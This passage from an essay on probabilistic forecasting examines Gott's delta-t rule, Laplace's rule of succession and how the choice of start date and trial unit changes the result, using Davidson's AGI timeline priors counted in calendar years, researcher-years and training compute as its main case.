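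That seems a fair defence of the direction of the inference, from a longer past to a longer future. It is a weaker defence of the formula t/(T+t), since many other formulas would also favour the older geyser. Monton and Kierland mostly defend the direction. They call any such change of opinion a "Gott-like shift" and accept that background knowledge determines its size. A marriage that has lasted for decades will probably outlast one that is two weeks old, but Gott's formula would be the wrong way to predict how long either will last.

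Caves objects to the step in Gott's argument where the age becomes known. Nelson (2009), in *How and how not to make predictions with temporal copernicanism*, describes Gott's problem as one in which we observe both that a process is under way and that it began a certain time ago. Caves argues that Gott ignores what we can learn from the first of these facts.

Let w(D) be the prior weight on a total duration D. Someone who arrives at a random time is more likely to find a long-lasting thing in progress than a short-lived one, in proportion to how long it lasts. Finding it in progress therefore changes the weight to

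D × w(D).

The visitor then learns the thing's age, T. If the moment of arrival is random, every age from 0 to D was equally likely, so this particular age had a probability density of 1/D. Multiplying by that gives

D × w(D) × 1/D = w(D)

for every duration longer than T. The two effects of arriving at random cancel. All that the visitor has learned from the age is that durations shorter than T are impossible, and the forecast for the rest depends entirely on the prior. Bostrom had raised the same objection in 1997. He adds that Gott's method would be legitimate if the observer could not have arrived before the thing began or after it ended.

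Caves accepts the rule for things whose age we do not know. Half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, whatever the distribution of lifetimes, provided such things begin at a steady rate. Gott's best evidence is a check of his 95 per cent intervals against the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. He reported a success rate of 94.55 per cent, with one case still open. But by the same reasoning, if the date was random, about 95 per cent of the leaders would have been in the middle 95 per cent of their time in office even if the formula failed badly for new leaders and for long-serving ones.

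Gott's formula will be about right on average for a pack of dogs of mixed ages, but it fails badly for an old dog, giving a 12-year-old an even chance of reaching 24. Caves collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. For each of the six that were over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Forecasters who rely on the length of a quiet record always know that length, so they are like someone betting on a particular dog whose age they know.

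The formula still follows from Caves's analysis if w(D) is proportional to 1/D², which he thinks is appropriate when we can identify no time scale in the thing's past or future. Monton and Kierland, who use 1/D, reply that this prior can describe the things that exist now rather than all the things that ever exist. A weight of 1/D² on all things becomes D × 1/D², or 1/D, on those in progress, so both approaches lead to the same forecast. They disagree about how often we are ignorant enough to use the formula. Caves finds time scales nearly everywhere, even in the examples Gott used to introduce the rule.

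One of Caves's examples resembles the forecasts discussed here. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Caves calculates that Gott's formula gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005, whereas assuming that each of 30 clubs had the same chance every year gives 26 per cent. They won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second estimate takes into account the number of teams competing, which cannot be inferred from the 79 years without a title.

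Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, argues that the rule contradicts itself even on one clock. If one play has run for 100 weeks and another for ten, the rule gives the older play a 100/110 chance of still running ten weeks from now and the newer one a 10/20 chance. But "both plays are running" has also been true for ten weeks, so the rule gives it a 10/20 chance of still being true then. This implies that the older play is certain to survive if the newer one does. If the plays were independent, the chance that both survive would be 45 per cent rather than 50.

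In a comment on Weatherson's post, the economist John Quiggin said that Gott had essentially rediscovered the principle of indifference, along with its defects. Another commenter objected that a person can know a raffle ticket was drawn at random without knowing how many tickets there were, and might likewise have positive grounds for thinking that a moment was random. Quiggin replied that the problem is specifying when we have such grounds. Weatherson's example suggests that we cannot have them for every description of the same record, so a forecaster also has to decide which quiet period to use in the formula.

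The rule also assumes that the thing will end. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) objected that Gott was not justified in assuming this about the human race, though Monton wrote in a 2005 note that he now thought Gott was mostly right. For an event that has never happened, the assumption means that the event must happen eventually, because t/(T+t) approaches 1 as t grows. That is hard to accept for something that may be impossible, though it matters less over a decade than over a millennium.

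A forecaster who doubts that the observer arrived at a random moment can still get t/(T+t) from Laplace's rule, or by giving every hazard equal weight. Neither derivation assumes anything about when the observer arrived, so Caves's objection about random arrival no longer applies, although a critic can still ask why anyone should weight the hazards equally. Goodman's objection still applies, because both derivations assume a constant hazard, and a hazard is a chance per unit of exposure. In a growing population, the risk of extinction cannot be constant both per year and per birth unless it is zero.

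## Choosing the start date

Whichever clock forecasters use, they must choose when to start counting failures. In the formula t/(T+t), the start date determines T, the length of the record, and t is the length of the forecast period. The odds of the event are t to T, so halving the record doubles the odds. It also nearly doubles the probability if the record is much longer than the forecast period. If the record is shorter than the forecast period, the probability is already above one half, so a later start date can move it closer to 1 but can't double it.

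| Length of quiet record | Chance of the event in the next ten years | The same chance if the record is half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 years | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 years | 50% | 66.7% |
| 1 year | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Moving the start date by ten years barely changes the estimate when the record is a thousand years long, but it matters much more when the record is short. A forecaster who counts 20 years gets an estimate of 33 per cent, while one who counts ten gets 50 per cent.

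### Five start dates for AGI

Davidson looks for a start date such that earlier failure tells us very little about the chance of later success. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains why he usually chooses 1956: if nobody was seriously trying to build AGI before then, its absence is not very informative. He also tries other dates. With Laplace's rule and yearly trials, the probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 7 per cent counting from 1800, 20 per cent from 1956 and 43 per cent from 2000. The year 1800 stands for the Industrial Revolution, and 2000 is roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, which Davidson defines as 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second for $1 billion.

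All three figures assume a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson repeats the calculation with lower first-trial probabilities and adds three more start dates, 1945, around 1650, and 5000 BC. The first digital computer dates from 1945, and philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650. The argument for 5000 BC is that people have tried to automate parts of their work since society began, and AGI would automate all of it.

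| Start date | First-trial probability of 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the choice of date changes the estimate by a factor of about 80. With 1/1000, the three most recent dates give the same answer, because someone who expected to wait about a thousand years learns little from either two or seven decades of failure. If the count starts in 5000 BC, the first-trial probability makes almost no difference, because 7,000 failures outweigh any of these priors.

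### Giving early years less weight

Davidson thinks the figures for 5000 BC are misleading because they assume that a year in the Bronze Age had the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the 1990s. He keeps the early start date but counts each early year as a fraction of a trial. He tries basing the fraction on three measures: world population, the percentage growth of the world economy, and growth in French income per head. The reasoning for population is that twice as many people should make twice as much progress. French income stands for technological progress in the leading countries, and he chose France because it has usable data and was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times. He scales each measure so that the average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial.

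Weighting the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 by population reduces them to 168 trials, while weighting by economic growth gives 220 and by technological progress 139. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the estimate rises from 0.23 per cent to 5.4, 4.6 and 6.0 per cent respectively, still well below the 12 per cent from starting in 1956. Laplace's rule gives between 5.3 and 7.3 per cent with the same weights, so Davidson concludes that anyone who takes very early start dates seriously should estimate between 1 and 7 per cent, whatever their first-trial probability.

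Weighting years by population means counting person-years, and the forecast period should be counted the same way. In Davidson's figures, the years from 2020 to 2036 still count as 16 trials. World population averaged a little over 5 billion between 1956 and 2020 and will probably average more than 8 billion over the forecast period, so those 16 years would count as about 26 trials. This raises the estimate from Laplace's rule from 6.4 to about 10 per cent.

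### Trading the start date against the prior

Extra failures and a lower first-trial probability have the same effect on the estimate, so a forecaster who moves the start date can make up for it by changing the prior. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/γ, the prior weight on a chance p per trial is proportional to

(1−p)^(γ−2).

Each failure multiplies this weight by 1−p. Suppose one forecaster starts counting A trials before another. When the second one starts, the first has already seen A failures, and her weighting has become

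(1−p)^(γ−2) × (1−p)^A = (1−p)^(γ+A−2).

That is exactly the prior of someone who starts on the later date with a first-trial probability of 1/(γ+A). From then on the two forecasters see the same trials, so if the second one adopts that prior they will agree about every forecast. Moving the start date back by A trials therefore has the same effect as adding A to γ. (With v virtual successes it adds A/v, so half a virtual success doubles the effect.)

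Davidson can keep 1956 as his start date and allow for earlier failures by lowering the first-trial probability. Starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/2 is equivalent to starting in 1956 with one of 1/141, 1/170 or 1/222, depending on the weights. All three lie within the range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 that he prefers on other grounds, such as the record of other ambitious technologies.

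The conversion is also a useful check on late start dates. Starting in 2000 with a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 19 per cent, and so does starting in 1956 with 1/6. Few people would say that the first year of AI research had a one-in-six chance of producing AGI, so 1/50 is less cautious than it may sound. Laplace's 43 per cent cannot be converted, because γ would have to be −42. With one virtual success and a 1956 start, the chance of success in the next 16 years can be no more than 20 per cent after 64 years of failure, so reaching 43 per cent requires disregarding the 44 years before 2000.

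A reader commenting on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a 2021 forum post, suspected Davidson of counting the failures twice. Davidson had lowered the first-trial probability because AGI is a "highly ambitious" technology, but the reader thought we know this only because 65 years of work have not produced it. If the reader is right, the effect is the same as moving the start date back to about 1892, which would cut the estimate given by Laplace's rule from 20 to 11 per cent. Davidson replied that it would have been fair to call AGI highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. He allowed that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, and that if so, the range was too conservative. It is hard to see how anyone choosing a prior after the fact could rule out such an influence.

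### Records that begin with an occurrence

Some quiet records start on the date of the last event. When Sevilla and Erdil wrote in 2022, Chile's most recent earthquake of magnitude 8 or more had been in September 2015, and they wanted to estimate the chance of another before 2030. The record was about 7 years long and the forecast period was 7.5 years. A forecaster might count one quake in seven years, add the virtual success, and put two successes into the formula. The chance of another quake would then be 1 − (7/14.5)², or 77 per cent.

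Sevilla and Erdil leave out the quake that opens the record. Because the forecaster chose to start there, the record would begin with a quake whether the hazard was high or low. That quake shows that the event is possible, but it is not evidence for one hazard over another. With only the virtual success left, the chance is 7.5/14.5, or 52 per cent, as given by the ordinary formula for an event that has never happened.

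If the record had begun on a date with no connection to the quakes, such as the day someone installed a seismograph, the quake would count. Often there is no such date. Sevilla and Erdil mention a list of pandemics that killed more than 3 per cent of humanity. The list begins with the Antonine Plague in the second century. If nobody knows how far back the historical evidence is good enough to reveal such a pandemic, the first known case may be the best available start date.

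The mistake matters less when there are more occurrences. Suppose the record begins with the quake of 2010 and also includes those of 2014 and 2015. With a hazard of λ per year and rounded gaps of four, one and seven years, the probability of the record is proportional to

λe^(−4λ) × λe^(−λ) × e^(−7λ) = λ²e^(−12λ).

Three quakes contribute only two factors of λ to the likelihood, because the first one sets the start date. Once we add the virtual success, the chance of another quake before 2030 is 77 per cent, and wrongly counting the first quake raises it to 86 per cent. With a record of fourteen quakes, the same mistake raises the chance only from 58 to 61 per cent.

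One way to bring the opening quake back into the calculation is to assume, as Gott does, that the forecaster is observing at a random moment. The time since the last quake then has a probability density of λe^(−λT), and the extra λ has the same effect as one more success, as Sevilla and Erdil note. A forecaster who starts from the scale-invariant prior and accepts Gott's assumption therefore gets 52 per cent without a virtual success. Adding one as well would return the estimate to 77 per cent.

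### Wedding guests

A start date can also be too recent when the forecaster asks the question because something has just begun. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, excludes weddings from his rule for this reason: "You are at the wedding precisely to witness its beginning." Applied an hour into the marriage, the rule would give a 96 per cent chance of it ending within the next day. He is happy for readers to apply the rule to their own relationship, employer or country on the day his article arrives, because the timing of a magazine delivery is unrelated to when any of those began.

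People often start to ask about accidents with a new technology because it has just been launched, so the launch seems the natural start date. The forecast is then made soon after the start date rather than at a random moment. After one year without a fatal accident, the formula gives a 91 per cent chance of one within the next ten years. It gives the same chance that the maker will go bankrupt and that the inventor will win a Nobel Prize, provided that neither has happened yet. Deriving the formula from Laplace's rule avoids the claim that the moment is random, but it doesn't make these figures any more believable, because with so short a record they come almost entirely from the prior.

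In July 2007, when the iPhone was about three weeks old, Brian Weatherson offered to bet that it would last more than another three weeks. Gott's rule put the chance of that at 50 per cent. A commenter replied that there was something special about that moment. Weatherson partly accepted this for the iPhone, but said that if he knew something special in that case, he knew something special about almost everything, and the rule was useless. He pointed out that Australia had had more than four million people for about a century, yet the rule gave only about a 90 per cent chance that it still would ten years later.

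Bostrom similarly complains in *The Doomsday Argument* that Gott never explains in detail when the rule applies. The wedding exception seems clearer than these critics allow. It covers cases where the start of the record is the reason for asking, as with the iPhone. Australia's population is a different case, because we ask about it at an ordinary enough moment but know too much about the country to rely on a rule that assumes ignorance.

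The exception is harder to apply when several things have start dates. Weatherson gives the example of two plays, one much older than the other. In response, one commenter argued that someone who finds both running cannot have arrived during the weeks when only the older play was on, so the moment is not a random point in the older play's run and the rule should not apply. Another commenter objected that anyone could then disqualify an observation by pointing to something that began more recently. This objection seems right, since there is always something more recent, and no long record would ever qualify.

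### Choosing the date by its result

A forecaster can also run the formula backwards. To get a probability p over a period t, the record has to have length

T = t(1−p)/p.

The estimated probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 depends on the chosen start date. It is 67 per cent if the record starts in 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It falls to 19 per cent with a start in 1950, when Alan Turing published his paper on whether machines can think, and to 8 per cent with a start in 1837, when Charles Babbage described his Analytical Engine. One could make a respectable case for each of these dates, so a forecaster who already has a number in mind can probably find a milestone that produces it, in which case the result only reflects the opinion the forecaster started with.

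The outcome seldom shows that a start date was badly chosen. Gott reports that three mathematicians at the University of Southampton applied his rule in 1993 to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years. They gave it a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 4.3 months and 546 years more, and it lost office three and a half years later. They could as easily have counted from the general election of April 1992, about a year and a half earlier. That would have raised the chance of a defeat within three and a half years from 20 to 70 per cent. But the 95 per cent range would have run from two weeks to about 58 years, so the prediction would have been counted as correct with either start date.

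Looking at the result first is not always wrong. Davidson says that he sometimes uses his view of a reasonable probability of AGI to constrain his inputs. An absurd result is a good reason to look for a mistake. He objects to the unweighted count from 5000 BC because technology advances much faster now than it did then, which is true whether it raises or lowers the estimate. A reason is much less convincing if the forecaster would have ignored it had it moved the estimate the other way.

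### When conditions really change

Sometimes a late start is right because the event was impossible earlier. The centuries before nuclear weapons, for example, are not evidence that nuclear war is unlikely. Even after an event becomes possible in principle, there may be a period when it could not yet have happened. Davidson suggests that someone who thinks AI research could not have produced AGI in its first ten years, because the early stages had to come first, could start counting in 1966. He acknowledges that the chance would in fact have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero that year. Starting in 1966 raises the Laplace's rule estimate from 20 to 23 per cent, but with a first-trial probability of 1/300 the estimate rises only from 4.2 to 4.3 per cent.

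The cost of a late start is the evidence it throws away. Suppose a change in conditions multiplied the hazard by k, so that a hazard of λ today was λ/k before. If there were A quiet years before the change and B since, the probability of the whole record is

e^(−λA/k) × e^(−λB) = e^(−λ(B + A/k)).

The correct length for the record is therefore B + A/k. Counting every year equally assumes k is 1, while starting the record at the change assumes k is infinite. Davidson's weights for early years are in effect rough estimates of 1/k.

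For the bridge in the first section, the estimate was 10 per cent counting from its opening 90 years ago and 25 per cent counting from the fitting of new cables 30 years ago. If the new cables doubled the hazard, the 60 years with the old cables count as 30 years with the new ones, and the estimate is 14 per cent. If the new cables halved the hazard, those 60 years count as 120, and the estimate is 6 per cent. An owner who fits better cables and restarts the count gets 25 per cent, two and a half times the estimate for keeping the old cables. Restarting raises the estimate whether the change made the bridge safer or more dangerous, because it discards only years without a failure.

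Even if the owner has no idea what k is, ignoring the first 60 years completely would mean assuming that they are irrelevant to the bridge as it is now. That might be reasonable if only the cables could fail, but it is hard to believe if the towers, deck and traffic are the same as before.

Whether to start the AGI count in 2000 also depends on whether AGI was possible before then. If no computer less powerful than a human brain could have been an AGI, however good its software, the years before 2000 were not real opportunities and 43 per cent is the right answer from Laplace's rule. If such a machine was merely less likely to succeed, the earlier failures still count, but for less. With a hazard four times as high after 2000 as before, the 44 earlier years count as 11, and the estimate is 33 per cent.

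## Time to AGI counted in years, researcher-years and computing power

The fullest published study of how the choice of trial unit changes a forecast is Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its data stop in 2020, so it is partly out of date. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much the inputs to AI research grew each year and that nobody has built AGI. This person doesn't know what AI systems can do, so the forecast depends on the prior and on how the person counts the failures.

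Laplace's rule, applied to calendar years from 1956, gives a 20 per cent probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Changing only the definition of a trial produces probabilities from 14 to 71 per cent. The highest comes from treating each year of work by one researcher as a trial. Growth of 8 per cent a year in the number of researchers is enough to give 71 per cent over 16 years, using the formula from the growing airline example, 1 − e^(−gt).

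### Three ways to count research

Davidson compares three trial definitions based on research effort. They differ in how much an extra researcher adds when many others are working, or have already worked, on the problem. The table uses Laplace's rule, with very short trials, for a field that begins with one researcher in 1956 and grows by 8 per cent a year.

| What counts as a trial | Trials per year as the field grows | Chance of AGI, 2020–2036 |
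|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Grow as fast as the number of researchers | 71% |
| Each 1% step in the size of that year's workforce | Rise in a straight line | 36% |
| Each 1% rise in all researcher-years so far | Stay constant | 20% |

Counting plain researcher-years ignores crowding, which reduces what each additional person contributes. Counting steps in the yearly workforce allows for it by making a year's trials proportional to the logarithm of the number of people at work. A team of a given size still counts for as many trials in 2020 as in 1960. Because trials per year rise linearly, this method is nearly the same as the squared-years clock from the discussion of Goodman's objection, and the probability is 1 − (64/80)², or 36 per cent.

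Davidson prefers to count percentage rises in cumulative researcher-years, so that each year's work counts for less the more work people have already done. He derives this from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. The model is

dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where δ is a positive constant. If φ is above zero, earlier progress makes researchers more productive, and if it is below zero, progress gets harder as the easier ideas run out.

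Davidson also assumes that φ is less than 1 and that each 1 per cent rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If φ were exactly 1, the growth rate of technology would be δL, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. But during the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate, which is evidence against φ being 1.

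To see what follows, divide the equation by A^φ and add up both sides from the beginning of research. The sum of L over time is R, the cumulative researcher-years, so

A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) = δR,

and therefore

A = [(1−φ)δR]^(1/(1−φ)).

The level of technology, A, is proportional to a fixed power of R. If φ is 0.5, that power is 2, and a 1 per cent rise in R always raises A by 2.01 per cent, whether R is a hundred researcher-years or a million. Each 1 per cent rise in R therefore has the same chance of producing AGI, which is how Davidson wanted to define a trial.

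Under this derivation, counting plain researcher-years instead requires one of two assumptions. The first is that φ is exactly 1, which goes against the evidence. The second is that φ is 0 and each absolute increase in A, rather than each percentage increase, has the same chance of success. Davidson finds the second assumption unappealing because it makes each successive 1 per cent of progress more likely to produce AGI than the last, whereas impressive breakthroughs do not seem to become more frequent in that way. It also narrows the range of technology levels at which AGI might arrive, although he thinks we are uncertain about that level by many factors of ten.

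His assumption about percentages is still an assumption, because twentieth-century growth data are evidence about φ but not about how the chance of AGI is spread over levels of technology.

He also rejects the plain researcher-year because, like the insurer's estimate based on flights, the yearly chance of success would stay at about 10 per cent even after a thousand years of 11 per cent growth without AGI. That seems unreasonable, since failure on that scale should make anyone doubt that success is near.

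Counting in plain researcher-years doesn't always give a high estimate, though. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year implies a 25 per cent chance of AGI within the first century. If we set the prior on researcher-years to give the same 25 per cent, and the field grows by 11 per cent a year, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is only 3 per cent, slightly below the 4 per cent from calendar years. But for the following 20 years it is 22 per cent, against 5 per cent from calendar years, because most of the century's research happens near its end. Davidson does not think anyone so uncertain about the difficulty of AGI should expect it to arrive within such a narrow period.

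### Carrying the prior from years to researcher-years

Once the first-trial probability is below one half, changing the trial unit raises a new problem, because a chance of 1/300 per year does not by itself determine the chance per 1 per cent rise in research. Davidson chose the yearly figure by looking at other ambitious technologies, transformative inventions and mathematical conjectures. *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* explains that hardly any of these succeeded at the first attempt, so he looked at how many had succeeded after a given number of trials and worked backwards to a first-trial probability.

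To convert the yearly figure, he reasons that switching from years to researcher-years should have left the forecast unchanged if AI research had grown as fast as a typical research field. He sets this expected growth at 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014. He puts the actual growth of AI research at 11 per cent a year, based on the AI Index 2019, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by an average of 11.4 per cent a year over two decades.

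The number of 1 per cent steps in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor. Since

ln(1.11)/ln(1.043) = 2.48,

each year of actual AI research contains as many trials as 2.48 years in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as 159 typical years and the next 16 as 40. With a median wait of 299 typical years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8 per cent,

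which is Davidson's central estimate for researcher-years and twice the 4 per cent from calendar years.

Dividing everything by 2.48 gives the same answer in calendar years, 16/(121 + 64 + 16). The exposure ratio is still 16/64, but the median wait has fallen from 299 years to 121, so the estimate doubles entirely because of the prior. Laplace's rule has no long median wait to shorten, so the same change of clock would leave its answer at 20 per cent.

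The result therefore depends on two growth rates, both hard to measure. In Davidson's sources, growth in AI research ranges from 3 to 21 per cent a year. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21 per cent a year between 2011 and 2018, while OECD data show AI publications growing by 9 per cent a year since 1980 but by only 3 per cent in the last decade of the series. Over that range, the estimate varies from 3.2 to 11 per cent. Doubling the expected growth to 8.6 per cent, the high end for individual fields, lowers the central estimate from 8 to about 5 per cent.

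Expected growth is the harder of the two to defend, because it is meant to be the growth rate the forecaster had in mind when choosing 1/300. If the technologies that informed that choice came from unusually fast-growing fields, the prior already allows for fast growth, and adjusting for it counts it twice. Davidson says that he tried to avoid this and that anyone who did not should give more weight to calendar years.

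Researcher-years and calendar years also give different probabilities over very long periods, because research cannot grow exponentially for ever. If it grows by 4.3 per cent a year until 2100 and then levels off, each further 1 per cent rise in the cumulative total takes longer than the last. Davidson's researcher-year prior then gives a 41 per cent chance of no AGI after 1.2 million years. The same prior counted in calendar years gives a chance of about 1 in 4,000.

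### Counting computing power

For computing power, Davidson defines a trial as a 1 per cent rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The growth model is the same as before, with this record replacing cumulative researcher-years. He would rather have used all the computation in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast. One drawback of using the record is that a year without a new record contains no trials, however many other large systems researchers train.

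The count starts with the computation that one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, and spending on the largest system had risen to about $4.6 million, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Together, these changes increased the amount of computation by 17.7 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Davidson assumed that the price would fall by another two orders of magnitude by 2036. Total growth over that period would be 3.3 orders of magnitude on his cautious path, where the largest system in 2036 costs $100 million, and 6.3 on his aggressive path, where it costs $100 billion.

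Davidson still needs a prior for computing power, so he asks how many doublings of computation are equivalent to one doubling of cumulative research. An OpenAI analysis had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computation, and cumulative research roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson uses five as his central figure.

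The conversion then runs as follows. A median wait of 299 years at the expected growth rate is 18.2 doublings of research. At five doublings of computation for each, this becomes 91 doublings, or 27.3 orders of magnitude. On the cautious path, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

3.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) = 7 per cent.

The aggressive path gives 12 per cent, and Davidson averages this with the estimate from the cautious path to get about 10 per cent. The exchange rate between research and computation matters as much as the spending forecast. The cautious path gives 13 per cent if one doubling of computation is worth one doubling of research, but 4.4 per cent if it takes ten doublings of computation to equal one of research.

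His central estimate with computing power as the trial unit is 15 per cent, so the change of unit accounts for only part of the rise from 4 per cent. Most of the rest comes from a later start date. If an AGI needs at least as much computing power as a human brain, and its developers must run it for at least two weeks to get it working, no system that used less than about 10²¹ FLOP could have succeeded. GPT-3 used about 3×10²³ FLOP, so a count that starts at 10²¹ includes only 2.5 orders of magnitude of failure instead of 17.7. With the same median wait as before, the later start raises the cautious estimate from 7 to 10 per cent and the aggressive one from 12 to 17 per cent.

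Davidson pairs the late start with a different prior. He gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the time a system uses 10⁴¹ FLOP, his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems throughout evolution. The median wait is then 20 orders of magnitude, and the estimates become 13 and 22 per cent.

Another model keeps the 1956 start but puts the even chance at 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs in 30 years. It gives 9 and 16 per cent. The last model spreads a prior probability of 80 per cent evenly between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 4 per cent for each order of magnitude, and leaves 20 per cent for larger amounts. It gives 15 and 29 per cent. Davidson weights these three models and the original conversion equally, so half the weight is on a late start. The average is 15 per cent.

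He admits that he does not literally believe any of the biological hypotheses. Using them also breaks his rule of ignoring arguments about how someone might build AGI, because they are estimates of how much computation it would need. The 15 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with the 4 and 8 per cent, which do not rely on such estimates.

Counting in researcher-years or computing power also makes the estimate more sensitive to other choices, because there are more failed trials. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 hardly changes Davidson's central estimate in calendar years, but in researcher-years it raises the estimate from 8 to 10 per cent, or from 15 to 25 per cent with his high-end inputs. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers that high-end estimate from 15 to 9 per cent.

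### What the reviewers disputed

Open Philanthropy asked several academics, including the economist Robin Hanson, to review the report. Another reviewer, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, thought it was the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, but said he would not bet money on its conclusions.

Halpern objected partly that the list of relevant factors seemed open-ended. The author had started with calendar years and then added researchers and computing power, and Halpern suspected that ten clever people would think of more. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or a country that feared losing the race might attack the leader. Either event would change the chance of success from one trial to the next. He also pointed out that if the number of AI researchers kept growing exponentially, it would eventually exceed the world's population.

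Davidson accepted that the report probably leaves out such factors and said readers should treat it as one perspective among several. That seems the right answer to a general worry about missing factors, but it weakens the case for any particular trial unit. If a policy halted large training runs, for instance, trials measured in computing power would stop accumulating while those measured in calendar years continued.

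Halpern's main complaint was that a single probability doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias may both give heads a probability of one half. Halpern would keep a set of weighted probabilities and choose the action that minimises the worst weighted regret, instead of averaging the probabilities and maximising expected benefit. Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis, and that comparing decision rules would mean specifying possible actions and their consequences.

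He did offer a small example in which investing in AI safety research yields 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far off, while not investing yields 1 either way. Four out of five equally credible forecasts say that AGI is far off. Investing yields 3/5 on average, so someone maximising expected benefit would not invest. But an investor could regret at most 1, whereas someone who did not invest could regret 2, so Halpern's rule favours investing. A forecaster who reports only the average of the five forecasts would hide the disagreement that this decision depends on.

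Davidson's method treats AI research as a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. He discusses with the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser the objection that real research builds on earlier results, and that nobody could have produced AGI in the first year. One reply is to start the count later, as in his example of 1966. Another is to change the model so that AGI requires several separate achievements.

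Suppose there are two, each with an even chance of being complete after about a century. By 2020 each has a 39 per cent chance of being complete, and by 2036 a 45 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that both are complete is 15.4 per cent by 2020 and 20 per cent by 2036. Given that at least one was still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

(20 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4) = 5.4 per cent.

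The single-achievement model with the same chance of AGI in its first century gives 4.2 per cent. With 100 achievements the figure is 6.9 per cent. Davidson finds that when the achievements must also come in order, the yearly chances after 50 years are within a factor of about two of those in the simple model. He concludes that the unrealistic assumption of independent trials matters much less than the inputs.

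This is a good answer for the person in isolation, who doesn't know how many steps remain, but it is much less useful for anyone who does. The models give similar estimates only because they all leave out how much of the work is already done. If two independent achievements are still missing, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20 per cent chance by 2036, the chance of both is 4 per cent. With three missing, it is 0.8 per cent. Knowing that only one easy step remained would raise the estimate.

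### The inputs since 2020

Computing power has grown much faster than Davidson's cautious path assumed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is 3.2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, so nearly all the growth that the cautious path spread over 16 years happened in about five. Growth averaged more than 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.4 on the aggressive path.

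If AGI has not arrived, these are more failed trials. They lower the estimate only slightly, because the prior already implied a long wait. With the 1956 start, the denominator before any forecast is added rises from 45.0 to 48.2 orders of magnitude, which reduces the chance of success per order of magnitude by about 7 per cent. But in the model that spreads the chance evenly up to 10⁴¹ FLOP, the same failures raise the chance for the next order of magnitude from 4.4 to 5.2 per cent, because fewer orders of magnitude remain before AGI becomes very likely.

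The next table applies Davidson's central priors to the ten years from 2026 to 2036. It assumes that cumulative research has grown by 11 per cent a year throughout and will continue to, and that the largest training run in 2026 is the size of Grok 4's. If the largest run is already ten times that size, the estimates for a given amount of further growth hardly change.

| Clock and start date | Growth assumed, 2026–2036 | Chance of AGI |
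|---|---|---|
| Calendar years from 1956 | None needed | 2.6% |
| Cumulative researcher-years from 1956 | 11% a year | 5.0% |
| Largest training run, from $1 of computing in 1956 | 18-fold | 2.5% |
| | 1,600-fold | 6.2% |
| | 2.5 million-fold | 12% |
| Largest training run, from 10²¹ FLOP | 18-fold | 4.6% |
| | 1,600-fold | 11% |
| | 2.5 million-fold | 20% |

The calendar estimate is lower than Davidson's 4 per cent mainly because it covers ten years instead of 16. The six extra years of failure lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researcher-year estimate would be 2 per cent with growth of 3 per cent a year throughout, and 7 per cent with growth of 21 per cent.

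When the trial unit is computing power, the estimate depends almost entirely on future growth. The 18-fold increase follows from Davidson's price forecast if spending stays level. The 2.5 million-fold increase assumes that the trend since GPT-3 continues for another ten years. At his forecast prices, a training run of that size would cost nearly $200 trillion in 2036, more than the world economy produces in a year. The trend therefore has to slow unless computation becomes far cheaper than he expected.

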